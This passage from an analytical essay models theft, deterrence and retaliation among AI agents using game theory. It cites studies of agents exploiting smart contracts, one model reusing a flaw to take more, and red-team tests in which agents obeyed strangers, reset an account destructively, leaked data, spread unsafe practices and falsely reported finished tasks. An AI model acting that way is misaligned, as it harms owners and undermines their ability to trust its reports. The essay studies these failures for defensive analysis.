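A small game, simpler than Grossman and Kim's, shows when an owner can keep thieves away altogether. The owner first chooses H. The attacker sees H and then chooses G. A successful attack brings the attacker A and costs the owner L. (In the earlier condition for profitable theft, L was the thief's loss from a failed raid.) The attacker's expected profit is

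A × θG / (H + θG) − G

The first unit of attack adds the most to the attacker's expected gain. When G is close to zero, one more unit adds θA/H to that gain and costs 1. If H is at least θA, even the first unit adds no more than it costs, so the attacker doesn't attack.

If H is lower, the attacker spends until one more unit gains only what it costs:

AθH / (H + θG)² = 1

The chance of success is then 1 − √(H/θA), and the owner's total expected cost is

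H + L × [1 − √(H/θA)]

One more unit of defence saves the owner L/(2√(θAH)). This equals the unit's cost when H = L²/(4θA). If that amount is θA or more, the owner stops at θA, because the attacker has already given up. This happens when

θ ≤ L/(2A)

In an ordinary theft, the thief gains what the owner loses, so A = L and the threshold is 0.5. The next table shows the calculation for property worth 100.

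| Attack advantage (θ) | Owner's defence (H) | Attacker's spending (G) | Chance of theft | Owner's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25 | 0 | 0% | 25 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 0% | 50 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 75 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 18.75 | 75% | 87.5 |

Complete security is expensive even when defence has the advantage. Above the threshold, each unit of defence spending achieves less, so the owner spends less on defence and accepts some theft.

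Deterrence also depends on the order of moves. If both sides chose at the same time, an owner who expected no attack would spend nothing on defence, which would make an attack worthwhile. So the owner has to set up the defence first, and the attacker has to know about it.

The ratio of L to A matters as much as θ. If a thief can sell a stolen account for only a fifth of its value to the owner, A is 20 against an L of 100, and the threshold rises to 2.5. If a trading platform would bear only a fifth of its customers' losses, L is 20 against an A of 100, and the threshold falls to 0.1. Copying a file also changes the ratio, because the owner keeps the original. A court that recovers half of what thieves take halves both A and L, which halves the cost of deterrence but leaves the threshold unchanged. A fine lowers only A, so it reduces the cost of deterrence and also raises the threshold.

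The owner does worse as θ rises, but the waste rises and then falls. In this example, the two sides' combined spending peaks at about 56 when θ is two-thirds and falls to 31 when θ is 2. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* reaches a similar result for states that choose their arms and then decide whether to attack. States are worst off when the attacker's advantage is intermediate, because deterrence then requires many arms and the wars that still happen are large.

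That result needs care when applied to property, because owners who expect to lose what they make will make less. Grossman and Kim's companion paper, *Predation and Accumulation* (1995), models two dynasties, one of which may prey on the other. While the predator is poor, its prey loses less by tolerating theft than it would spend on deterring it. Over generations, the predator grows richer relative to its prey and the prey invests less, until the prey starts spending on deterrence. Owners of AI agents might likewise tolerate small thefts that finance larger ones.

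Owners can also avoid theft by avoiding trade. *Trade and Security, I* (Anderson and Marcouiller, 1997) models an economy in which people choose between production and predation. Trade survives only under a narrow range of assumptions about security, although defence fully deters theft in two-thirds of the outcomes with trade. Outside that range, nobody trades or steals. An absence of attacks among AI agents would therefore be weak evidence that their property was secure, because the agents might not be trading.

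### One attack, many victims

An attacker who finds a flaw in a program can often use it against everyone who runs that program, whereas a burglar has to break into each house separately.

Suppose K owners run the same software, and an attack that works on one works on all of them at no further cost. The attacker's prize is then KA, while each owner still loses only L. For an owner who has to build a defence alone, the threshold becomes L/(2KA). For ordinary theft this is 1/(2K), which is 0.05 with 10 owners and 0.0005 with 1,000.

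If θ = 0.25 and an owner's property is worth 100, a defence of 25 is enough to deter a thief with one target. Deterring a thief with 10 similar targets would take a defence of 250, which is more than the property is worth. The owner's best choice is then to spend 10 and accept an 80% chance of theft.

But a defence can be copied too. If the 10 owners pay for one fix that protects all of them, their joint loss from an attack is 10L, and the threshold returns to L/(2A). The fix still costs 250, but each owner pays 25, the same as before. The owners have to agree to share the cost, and each would prefer the others to pay, as the gold miners did. A software company that sells to all 10 can solve this by including the cost in its price.

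A shared fix helps only the owners who install it in time. If the attack and the fix start spreading at the same moment and reach unprotected owners at rates u and v, the attack reaches a fraction u/(u + v) of them first. With 1,000 owners and a fix that spreads nine times as fast as the attack, the attacker still reaches 100, and the threshold is only 0.005. The fix would have to reach all but one of the owners first to bring the threshold back to 0.5, so defenders need a head start, not just a somewhat faster fix.

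In a study published by Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues saw AI agents reuse attacks in this way. They tested agents on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money. In one simulated case, OpenAI's GPT-5 used a flaw to take $1.12 million, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million because it looked for every place where the same flaw would work. Reuse therefore multiplied the amount taken by roughly three, a factor far below the values of K above, though a flaw in a widely used program could have many more victims.

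### When both sides search harder

In the formula with θ, doubling both G and H leaves the odds unchanged. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) doubt that real conflicts work like this. They expect growing investment on both sides to favour the attacker at first and the defender later.

A wall illustrates their reasoning. A defender who can afford to wall off only half a border gets little protection, because the attacker can go around it. Spending twice as much closes the gap and makes the wall far more than twice as useful. They cite the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that stopped short of the Belgian border, partly because of cost.

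For software, the gaps are flaws that the attacker has found and the defender hasn't. Suppose that a program has N flaws and that each side finds x of them at random. The attacker can then expect to hold

x × (N − x) / N

flaws that the defender doesn't know about. With 100 flaws in total:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

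Better tools for finding flaws help attackers until each side can find half of them, and help defenders after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the short-term effect of automation is ambiguous, because automated tools may also tend to find the same flaws. Overlap helps the defender, who can fix the flaws that both sides know about. In Anthropic's flaw-finding experiment, the larger search found more than half of the flaws that the smaller one did.

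The calculation leaves out new flaws, which defenders have to keep up with. It also counts a flaw as closed as soon as the defender finds it, and recent tests of AI agents suggest that this assumption favours the defender too much.

### The price of finding a flaw

Much of the evidence on costs comes from smart contracts, because researchers can copy a past state of the blockchain, let an agent attack the copy and measure in dollars how much it steals. Smart contracts are also a hard case for defenders. According to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), attacks on them often cause instant, irreversible losses, whereas owners of ordinary software can often contain or reverse the damage.

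*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) describes an agent that reads a smart contract, writes an attack, runs it on a copy of the blockchain and revises it after each failure. Gervais and Zhou tested the agent with six language models on 36 contracts that thieves had already robbed. For 26 of the contracts, at least one model produced a working attack. The best model, OpenAI's o3-pro, succeeded in 54% of its runs at an average cost of $3.59.

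They then asked when such searches pay. Suppose that a scan costs $3, that one contract in 1,000 has a usable flaw, and that an attacker and a defender with the same tools each have an even chance of finding it first. If a flawed contract holds V dollars, the attacker's expected profit per scan is

0.001 × V/2 − 3

which is positive when V is more than $6,000. The defender in their calculation earns a bounty of 10% of V for reporting the flaw, and so needs V to be more than $60,000. The gap then feeds on itself. An attacker who takes $100,000 can pay for about 33,000 more scans, while a bounty hunter who earns $10,000 for the same flaw can pay for about 3,300. Gervais and Zhou conclude that attackers could dominate unless bounties come close to the full value at risk or defenders' costs fall tenfold.

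The tenfold gap comes entirely from the size of the bounty. An owner who scans their own contract saves all of V, so they break even at the same $6,000 as the attacker. If they scan it before putting it on the blockchain, they aren't racing an attacker, and they break even at $3,000. In the deterrence game, relying on bounty hunters is like having a defender whose L is a tenth of A, which cuts the threshold from 0.5 to 0.05. The figures are therefore stronger evidence against leaving defence to outsiders than for a general advantage in attack.

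Gervais and Zhou assumed that one contract in 1,000 was flawed. Xiao and colleagues later found a similar rate when they ran agents in October 2025 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. GPT-5 and the other model they used each found two contracts that an attacker could exploit. GPT-5's scans cost $1.22 per contract, or $1,738 for each flawed contract it found. The average theft would have brought in $1,847, leaving a profit of $109.

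Such a thin profit would draw hardly anyone away from honest work, but the figure is more than a year old. If costs have fallen 13-fold since then, as Roodman's estimate for AI in general would imply, finding each flawed contract would now cost about $134. The cost of owners' scans would have fallen by the same factor. The biggest change is that contracts once too small to interest a thief are now worth searching.

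The deterrence game also implies that owners with more to lose should defend themselves better. Xiao and colleagues found no meaningful link between an attack's complexity and its takings, which depended mainly on how much money the contract held. But they studied only contracts that thieves had already robbed, so well-defended ones may be missing from the data.

### The price of fixing one

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested attack and repair on the same kind of contract. The researchers collected 541 past thefts and told agents where each flaw was. An attacking agent's score was the share of the original thief's profit that it took, capped at 100%. A repairing agent had to block the original attack without breaking any of the legitimate past transactions that the researchers replayed.

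| GPT-5.5 | Attack | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 43.7% | 23.4% |
| Cost per attempt | $2.39 | $2.31 |

Each attempt at repair cost about as much as an attempt at theft but worked only about half as often, so a working fix cost around $10, compared with about $5.50 for profit equivalent to one full theft. The scores are not strictly comparable, since repair earned no partial credit and was tested on fewer cases. The repairing agents could also study a record of the original attack, which gave them an advantage.

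Agents could easily block attacks if their fixes were allowed to block normal transactions too. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 98.9% of the attacks, but only 1.1% of its fixes left normal transactions working. Attackers don't have to keep those transactions working, because they can profit even if the attack breaks the contract.

These sums are tiny next to the median theft in the collection, which was $49,000. Even if a fix costs twice as much as an attack, hardly any owner would refuse to pay $10 for it. A bigger obstacle is that many owners couldn't install a fix. Only 153 of the 541 contracts let the owner replace the code, so the flaw was permanent in the other 72%. This obstacle is peculiar to smart contracts. Companies routinely update ordinary software, and Huang and colleagues' results don't show that attackers have the same advantage there.

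### How long flaws stay open

Speed matters as well as cost. Gervais and Zhou replayed past attacks on earlier states of the blockchain to find how long each contract had been vulnerable before the theft. Half of the flaws were exploitable for more than 24 days, and 83% for more than an hour. An average run with o3-pro took 34 minutes, so a defender who was looking would usually have had time to find the flaw first.

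If o3-pro started work as soon as a contract became vulnerable, it had a 46.5% chance of finding a working attack before the real thief struck. The chance fell to 27% if it started a day later and 21% if it started a week later.

Most of the thieves behind these figures didn't have AI agents. Gervais and Zhou point out that past data would no longer apply once attackers had the same tools, so the windows are probably shorter now. The figures also measure how long thieves took, and give little information about how quickly owners can respond.

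Inexpensive scans and fixes do little to protect property that nobody is looking after. Xiao and colleagues wrote to the developers of one of the two flawed contracts and got no answer, though an anonymous volunteer eventually rescued the money. They found no way to contact the developer of the other, and a thief used its flaw to take about $1,000 four days after the agents discovered it.

### Agents that obey strangers

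An attacker can also get at property by tricking the agent that guards it, as in Alhindi's tests. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) tested six agents that had their own email accounts, storage and control of a computer. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers talked to them and tried to make them misbehave.

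In one case, a researcher asked Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed, but then revealed that a secret existed. The researcher told it to delete the email that contained the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, and after she kept pressing, it offered to reset its whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved, and approved again when Ash asked her to confirm. Ash then reset the account and lost access to its mail.

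Ash's safeguard was to ask for confirmation before doing something drastic, but it asked the stranger who wanted the reset instead of its owner. The attack took the researcher a few messages, which suggests a high θ for this kind of attack. She also gained nothing of value, so the game above predicts that a small defence should have been enough to deter a self-interested attacker. A rule that only the owner can approve a reset might have been enough.

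The researchers identified at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when they hadn't, which would make it harder for an owner to notice a theft.

Shapira and colleagues looked for weaknesses and did not estimate how often agents fail. They gave the agents more freedom than usual and did not follow the security advice for OpenClaw, the software the agents ran on. That advice is to keep untrusted people away from the channels through which an agent takes instructions.

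The same weakness could have a very large K, because a message that fools one agent may well fool others that run the same model with the same settings, and a developer may have thousands of customers. The developer could also correct the fault for all of them at once by changing the model or its default settings. OpenClaw's advice, by contrast, was already available to everyone but protects only the owners who follow it.

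## Fast raids, attribution and retaliation

An owner who can't afford a defence that keeps thieves away may still deter them by threatening to punish them afterwards. Speed weakens this threat because a raid by software may be over before the victim notices it, but also strengthens it because the victim's software can retaliate just as quickly. To retaliate, the victim first has to identify the raider, and the penalty has to fall on someone who would mind it.

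### What it takes to deter a raid

Suppose that a raid gains the thief g, that the victim identifies the thief with probability q, and that an identified thief suffers a penalty F. The thief can expect to make g − qF, so the threat deters the raid if

q × F ≥ g

If a raid yields 10 and the penalty is 40, a 25% chance of being identified is enough to deter the thief. If faster raids leave fewer traces and that chance falls to 5%, the penalty has to be 200, which may be more than the thief owns. Under anarchy the victim also has to inflict the penalty itself, so it needs arms even if it never intends to take anything.

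Punishing innocent parties weakens the threat. If the victim punishes an innocent party with probability q0, that party raises its risk only from q0 to q by turning thief, and the condition becomes

(q − q0) × F ≥ g

With q at 25% and q0 at 10%, the penalty needed to deter a raid worth 10 rises from 40 to 67.

### Trading bots on Ethereum

For years, bots on Ethereum have been taking one another's profits within seconds. These bots are specialised programs, not language-model agents, so they are better evidence about speed than about what agents would choose to do.

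A trade on Ethereum takes effect only when it enters a block, a batch of transactions that the network adds to its ledger every few seconds. Until then, anyone who can see the trade may be able to act before it. Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019), in *Flash Boys 2.0*, described bots racing for the same opportunities, such as an offer with a mistyped price. Bots that paid higher fees went first, so the bots bid against each other. In one contest, a bot raised its bid and its rival topped it 0.06 seconds later. By 2019 bots had made at least $6 million from the simplest opportunities of this kind.

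A bot can also copy somebody else's trade without understanding it or spending time looking for the opportunity. *The Blockchain Imitation Game* (Qin, Livshits and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that reproduces a pending transaction and redirects the profit to itself. It took 0.07 seconds on average, well within the roughly 13 seconds between blocks. Run on a year of past transactions, it could have made $149 million on Ethereum.

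The same speed could help victims. Qin and colleagues' program could have copied 35 known thefts on Ethereum and a similar network before they took effect. A well-meaning operator could have used it to take the money first and return it.

In practice, thieves learned to hide their transactions by using private channels. Of 158 thefts that *BACKRUNNER* (2024) examined, 141 went through such channels and only 17 were visible before they entered a block. Bots that tried to beat thieves to the funds rescued less than $31.5 million. They also bid against one another, and the fees reduced what they could save.

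Ordinary traders now use private channels too, mainly to avoid sandwich attacks. Suppose a trader is about to buy a token at $1.00. A bot buys some first and pushes the price up to $1.01. The trader then pays the higher price and pushes it up further, and the bot sells at a profit. In the model's terms, this is appropriation because the bot adds nothing to output and gains at the trader's expense.

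*No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the private channels work. The share of Ethereum trades visible to the public before they took effect fell from 60% in mid-2023 to under 20% in mid-2026. Over those three years, 195 bots made about 1.8 million sandwich attacks on visible trades, and the daily number dropped sharply. Bots that specialised in private trades made only 30,607 sandwich attacks, with a total profit of about $255,000 after fees.

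Those attacks were possible because the channels leak information about trades. Some channels show a trade to bots that bid for the right to trade immediately after it, which does not necessarily hurt the original trader. About 63% of the victims' trades appeared in the records of at least one such auction, though Heimbach and colleagues could not prove that the attacker found them there. Private trades can also become visible when the network broadcasts a block and then discards it.

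Results on other networks vary widely. On Solana, which also has no public waiting area for trades, bots made 28 million sandwich attacks and kept $345 million. *How to Serve Your Sandwich* (2026) found no sustained or economically meaningful attacks on several networks built on Ethereum in which a single operator receives trades privately. Heimbach and colleagues found 1,889 attacks on one of these networks, Base, but the attacks earned only $2,416 in total after fees. Hiding trades can therefore protect them very well, but the protection depends on whoever can still see them.

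Competition leaves attackers with little profit. When many bots could see a trade from a discarded block, the median attacker kept one cent after fees, compared with $37 when few could see it. Published figures can overstate these profits. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* examined one month in which a public dashboard reported an average profit of $76 per attack. Three trades in nearly worthless tokens, which the dashboard had mispriced, accounted for 99% of the reported profit, and without them the average was under $1. A penalty of a few dollars per attack would deter bots with such small gains, if someone could identify and charge their owners.

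### Suspicion as cover

Identifying an attacker is harder when several parties could have attacked. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who faces several potential attackers, has imperfect evidence of who attacked, and retaliates only if it is sure enough. The defender can miss an attack, detect one that never happened, or blame the wrong party.

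If one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less. Attacking is then less risky for the others, so they attack more too. For example, Wolitzky told MIT News that if the US always blamed Russia and China, North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity.

Better detection can make this worse. In an example from the paper, attackers A and B are equally likely to get an opportunity, and the defender retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. The defender then improves its detection so that it never misses an attack by A, but some of the attacks it used to miss now look like B's.

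| What the defender sees | Attack by A, old detection | Attack by A, new detection | Attack by B, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| An attack that looks like A's | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| An attack that looks like B's | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With the old detection, A takes 80% of its opportunities to attack and B takes 50%. An attack that looks like A's is A's 76% of the time, and one that looks like B's is always B's. The defender retaliates in both cases, which deters each attacker when it has little to gain.

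With the new detection, an attack that appears to come from B would actually come from B only 38% of the time, so the defender stops retaliating against B. B then attacks at every opportunity. Because B now attacks more often, an attack that appears to come from A actually comes from A only 62% of the time. The defender therefore stops retaliating against A as well, and A also attacks whenever it can.

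Looking for conclusive proof can also backfire. Suppose the defender discovers a piece of code that only one attacker uses. When a suspicious event lacks that code, the defender is more likely to conclude that nothing happened. In Baliga and colleagues' example, the attacker then attacks at 33% of its opportunities, up from 25%. Reducing false alarms always helps, though, as does catching more attacks whose source is certain.

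Copying makes attribution harder because it adds suspects. Suppose that a clue always fits the guilty agent and fits an innocent one 1% of the time. If there are two equally likely suspects, an agent that fits the clue is guilty with 99% probability. With 1,000 suspects, about ten innocent agents would also fit the clue, and the probability falls to 9%. A defender that wants to be 75% sure before retaliating could act only if there were no more than 34 suspects.

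The code or style of an attack may be even weaker evidence of who launched it. Agents running the same model tend to make similar choices, as they did in Anthropic's experiments, so the attack may look as if it came from any customer who rents that model.

### Automatic retaliation

A program can retaliate without hesitation, which makes its threats more believable. In Baliga and colleagues' model, every potential attacker attacks less if the defender can commit to a policy in advance. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) found that a defender that attributes attacks imperfectly can sometimes deter them by signalling its ability to retaliate.

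Sometimes the best policy is to retaliate less often when the evidence is weak. In another of Baliga and colleagues' examples, a defender that commits to a retaliation policy in advance raises its chance of retaliating from 50% to 75% after strong evidence, but lowers it from 50% to zero after weak evidence. Once the threat has deterred most attacks, weak evidence is more likely to be a false alarm.

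Attackers can also use a fixed rule to work out what evidence to plant. According to US officials, Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses when they attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. Baliga and colleagues expect attackers to imitate parties already known to be aggressive and parties whose attacks are easy to identify. An agent whose attacks have a clear signature could therefore be the easiest to frame.

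The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (2026) describes how an attacker spent weeks baiting a sandwich bot on Ethereum with 66 counterfeit tokens and fake markets that looked like the opportunities it was built to exploit. The bot made real profits on small test trades. In larger trades, it left the attacker with permission to spend its money, and the attacker then took about $7.5 million in a single transaction. The attacker's identity was unknown and the bot's operator used a pseudonym, so neither would have been easy to punish. This bot traded for profit, but an attacker could use the same method to trick a program that retaliates.

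People who investigate before striking can sometimes catch such a mistake. In 1998 the US military blamed Iraq for attacks on its networks and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The attackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. A program that struck back as soon as it traced the attacks to Abu Dhabi would have hit the wrong target.

A mistaken strike may also start a wider conflict. If each strike provokes r more on average, one mistake leads to 1/(1 − r) strikes in total, which is 2 if r is 0.5 and 10 if r is 0.9. Once r reaches 1, there is no limit. Software could carry out a long chain of strikes before its owners noticed. Baliga and colleagues suggest that a party that can't tell who hit it may not hit back, so confusion might sometimes limit the escalation.

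An owner can block a suspected raid immediately and punish the suspect later. It makes sense to automate blocks because the owner can usually reverse a mistaken one, such as a frozen payment. A penalty that comes days later, when more evidence is available, can still deter theft as long as the thief can't disappear in the meantime.

### When the penalty falls on a copy

Even a correctly identified thief may be one of many copies, so punishing it may not deter its owner. Suppose a raid gains 10 and the only penalty is a ban on the agent's account, which costs the owner 2 to replace. The raid makes 8 even if the victim identifies the agent every time. If the penalty were instead a fine of 40 on the owner, a 25% chance of identification would reduce the raid's expected profit to zero.

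Owners of bots on Ethereum already replace one identity with another. Heimbach and colleagues used similarities in code and records of who created each bot to trace all seven bots that specialised in private trades to a single entity. Most of the bots operated one after another, with a new one taking over within a week of the last. The researchers don't say why the owner switched, but a ban on any one bot would probably have done the owner little harm. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) had already found that one operator was responsible for about 65% of the volume of attacks on private trades in late 2024.

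A victim could punish all of an owner's copies together. If the owner had 50 copies and replacing each cost 2, banning them all would cost the owner 100, and a 10% chance of identification would be enough to deter a raid. But the victim would need to know which copies the owner had. If it banned every agent running the same model, it would punish innocent customers, and a rival could get them all banned by framing one. The identity schemes that Chan and colleagues propose would help by linking each agent to a person or company that can pay.

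### Crime and punishment in CoordX World

For a penalty to deter, the offender must also want to avoid it. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested this with language-model agents in CoordX World, a simulated town that re-creates an earlier simulation, Emergence World. They compared punishing crimes with blocking them, using a system they had designed, so they had an interest in the result. They set out their hypotheses in advance, reported every run and published their code and data.

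Each of the 79 runs had ten agents, all using the same Grok model. The agents could work, talk and vote, and they had four tools for crime: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. In some runs, every action became a signed entry in a shared record. The record could serve as proof after a crime, or a rule could check each entry and block the crime before it happened.

In the first study, a signed record alone did not noticeably reduce crime. Worlds with only the record averaged 9 crimes and those with no enforcement averaged 12, but individual runs varied too much for the difference to be meaningful. Worlds that blocked crime had none, although one of the three still collapsed because agents ran out of energy. Other runs allowed a limited number of each crime, and in one of them agents used up their allowance of intimidation and turned to punching.

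The second study added punishment. A victim or witness could report a crime at the police station, and the offender lost points if the report was proven. In runs with uncertain proof, the chance of proving a crime matched the rate at which Australian police take legal action over similar crimes. In runs with certain proof, the signed record determined whether a report was proven. The totals below cover five runs of each kind.

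| | All crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Reports proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Uncertain proof | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Certain proof | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Crime blocked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anchor, an agent instructed to "manufacture productive conflict", committed 90% of the crimes in this study. In its reasoning, it treated a report as more conflict rather than as a drawback. Total crimes, most of them Anchor's, rose by more than a third when the researchers introduced punishment. The other nine agents committed fewer crimes when they could be punished, and fewest when proof was certain, so the threat may have deterred them.

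Few victims reported crimes, because they had to walk to the police station to do so. In the third study, agents could report from anywhere, and they reported about a third of crimes. The signed record proved 92% of reports, while witnesses proved 42%. Agents committed 118 crimes with the record and 154 without it. Agents other than Anchor committed 11 of the 118 and 28 of the 154. The prompt also told agents whether proof was certain, so the difference may have come from the warning as much as from the proof.

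Anchor received 54 of the 57 penalties in this study. The median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. Blocking avoids this drawback of relying on reports.

The penalties did not meet the deterrence condition, so these results don't show that adequate penalties fail. Hyland-Wood and colleagues calculate that an act of intimidation gained 80 points and that a proven report carried a penalty of 210. With a third of crimes reported, the expected penalty was about 69 points under certain proof and 34 under uncertain proof, both less than the gain. Deterrence would have required victims to report at least 38% of crimes under certain proof, or 78% under uncertain proof.

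A larger penalty might still have failed with Anchor. In the second study, the researchers also ran worlds in which these points had no effect, and crime fell in only half of the comparisons. Anchor seems to have followed its instructions more than its score. But this is weak evidence about agents whose owners want them to make money, because it comes from one aggressive character on one model, in runs of two or three simulated days. Such an owner could tell an agent to count penalties as costs.

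### A dishonest referee

An honest operator ran the town in the first three studies. In the fourth, the researchers divided the agents among three organisations and let one of them, the one that included Anchor, host the town. In some runs, a scripted program cheated by letting the host's agents commit crimes, deleting the evidence and filing false reports against the other organisations' agents. The researchers compared these runs with runs that used a shared record, which each organisation checked for itself. Each total again covers five runs.

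| | Crimes | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Honest host | 0 | None filed |
| Cheating host | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, nobody cheats | 0 | None filed |
| Shared record, one organisation cheats | 0 | 0 of 55 |

Anchor committed all 71 crimes, more than half of them against its own organisation. Agents filed 42 genuine complaints, and the cheating host upheld none. An honest host was as effective as the shared record, so the record's advantage is that nobody has to trust the host.

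The shared record succeeded largely because of its design. An action went ahead only if every other organisation approved it, so a single cheat could not carry out a crime. A report needed confirmation from every organisation except the accused's, and honest organisations never confirmed false reports. Two organisations working together might have been able to convict the third, but the researchers didn't test this. The agents also had no way to attack the record itself.

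Under a dishonest host, agents from the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, though the host had upheld none. They tried to attack the host's agents no more often than they did under an honest host, and none proposed expelling any of them. The researchers had expected victims to give up on the host or fight back.

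## Patience and fights without casualties

In the model, greater patience (a higher discount factor, δ) can lead to peace or to war, depending mainly on whether the loser of a fight can come back. Optimists expect patient agents to respect property because retaliation comes after a raid, so it deters only a party that cares what happens later.

### How patience can keep the peace

Suppose two parties, each with R units of resources, play the basic model repeatedly. They start with no arms, so each consumes R in every round. Both expect that if either seizes the other's output, they will arm in every later round as they do in the one-round model.

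A party that breaks the peace needs only a tiny amount of arms, because its rival has none. It consumes 2R in that round and R/(m + 1) in every round afterwards. A gain of 1 in every round from the next one onward is worth δ/(1 − δ) now, so peace holds if

R + R × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2R + R/(m + 1) × δ/(1 − δ)

The seizure gains R once and loses mR/(m + 1) in each later round. The condition is therefore δ/(1 − δ) ≥ (m + 1)/m, or

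δ ≥ (m + 1)/(2m + 1)

With m = 1, the threshold is 0.67. If R is 10, the raider gains 10 at once and gives up 5 in every later round. If a party discounts later rounds only because they may not happen, a δ of 0.67 means it expects three rounds, including the present one.

The threshold is 0.75 when m = 0.5 and 0.6 when m = 2. Higher decisiveness makes this kind of peace easier to keep, because the armed rivalry that follows a seizure is more wasteful. But peace is never the only stable outcome. If each party expects the other to arm in every round, both arm, however patient they are.

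There is some evidence that people respond to the future in this way. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó found that players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma were less opportunistic when they were more likely to play again, and that the effect was close to what theory predicts.

### Short rounds and short lives

A round in this model lasts as long as a victim needs to notice a seizure and arm. Short rounds bring δ close to 1, as with Salib and Goldstein's daily trades, so agents that respond quickly could have a high δ even if their owners are no more patient than other people.

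Short rounds help less if a raid can take savings as well as current output. If the victim has saved 100 rounds of output and the raider takes all of it, the threshold at m = 1 rises from 0.67 to 0.995. Halving the length of a round barely helps in this case, because the same savings then equal 200 rounds of output.

Other features of AI agents lower δ. An owner may shut an agent down early or replace it with a newer model, and an agent that can change its identity may escape retaliation. If the chance of being gone by the next round is 40%, δ can't be above 0.6. A known end date is even worse for restraint, because neither party has a reason to hold back in the last round. The threat of punishment therefore deters neither party in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round.

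However, the owner may outlast the agent. Someone who runs a series of agents keeps the property and suffers the retaliation, so the owner's patience may matter more than any one agent's. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) draws a similar distinction in bargaining. The prompt sets how patient its agents are between offers, and an exchange lasts seconds. But how much a delay hurts the people they represent depends on real time, including the time people spend reviewing and approving a deal.

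### How patience can lead to war

The peaceful result assumes that the victim can retaliate. If a seizure removes the victim for good and the raider keeps its resources, the raider consumes 2R in every round instead of R, so it is better off seizing at any δ. In *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2009) give this as the reason the usual argument for cooperation can fail.

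*Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) showed that two parties that are already armed may fight even when neither is mistaken about the other's strength. Settling would avoid the destruction of a fight, but winning today can bring a lasting advantage.

A simple version of their argument holds arms at the one-round level, mR/(m + 1). The two sides then produce 2R/(m + 1) together. In an armed peace they split it, and each consumes R/(m + 1) in every round. In a war, each has an even chance of winning, and the winner takes the share φ of current output that survives. From the next round on, the winner has all 2R of the resources and nobody to arm against. War beats armed peace if

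φR/(m + 1) + R × δ/(1 − δ) > R/(m + 1) + R/(m + 1) × δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ/(1 − δ) > (1 − φ)/m

| Current output that a war destroys | War pays if δ is above (m = 0.5) | War pays if δ is above (m = 1) | War pays if δ is above (m = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Half | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With m = 1, a party with a δ of 0.7 would keep an unarmed peace if its rival could retaliate forever, but if victory removed the rival, it would go to war even if doing so meant losing all current output.

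Other versions of the model lead to the same conclusion. One version, from the survey by Garfinkel and Skaperdas, has two periods, and war also destroys part of the second period's resources. If both periods count equally and m = 1, war is worthwhile when it destroys less than a fifth of those resources. In *An economic approach to analyzing civil wars*, Skaperdas (2007) suggests that this helps explain why the median civil war lasts seven years. If wars began only because each side misjudged the other's strength, fighting should soon correct the mistake. He admits he has not tested the explanation in depth.

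McBride and Skaperdas tested the theory in a laboratory. Their subjects chose between settling for a certain payoff and entering a risky conflict that changed their position in later rounds. They chose conflict more often when the game was more likely to continue. Together with Dal Bó's result, this suggests that a longer future leads people to cooperate in one game and fight in another.

### Arming for a decisive war

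Holding arms fixed understates the damage, because parties that expect a decisive war will arm more heavily for it. The prize is now the output that survives plus everything the winner will produce later:

φ(2R − G1 − G2) + 2R × δ/(1 − δ)

The same steps as in the one-round model give

G = mR/(m + 1) × [1 + δ/(φ(1 − δ))]

up to a maximum of R. Suppose that R = 10, m = 1 and δ = 0.33, and that a war destroys a fifth of current output. Each side then arms with 8.1 units instead of 5. Counting later rounds at their present value, each can expect 6.5 from the war, compared with 7.5 from an armed peace. Both would be better off if they could keep that peace, but once they have their arms, each prefers to fight.

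This agrees with *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996), which found that conflict wastes more when the parties value the future more, when their resources could grow faster and when fighting is more effective. Faster growth could matter a great deal for AI agents, since a lead in compute today might become a far larger one later.

### When nobody dies

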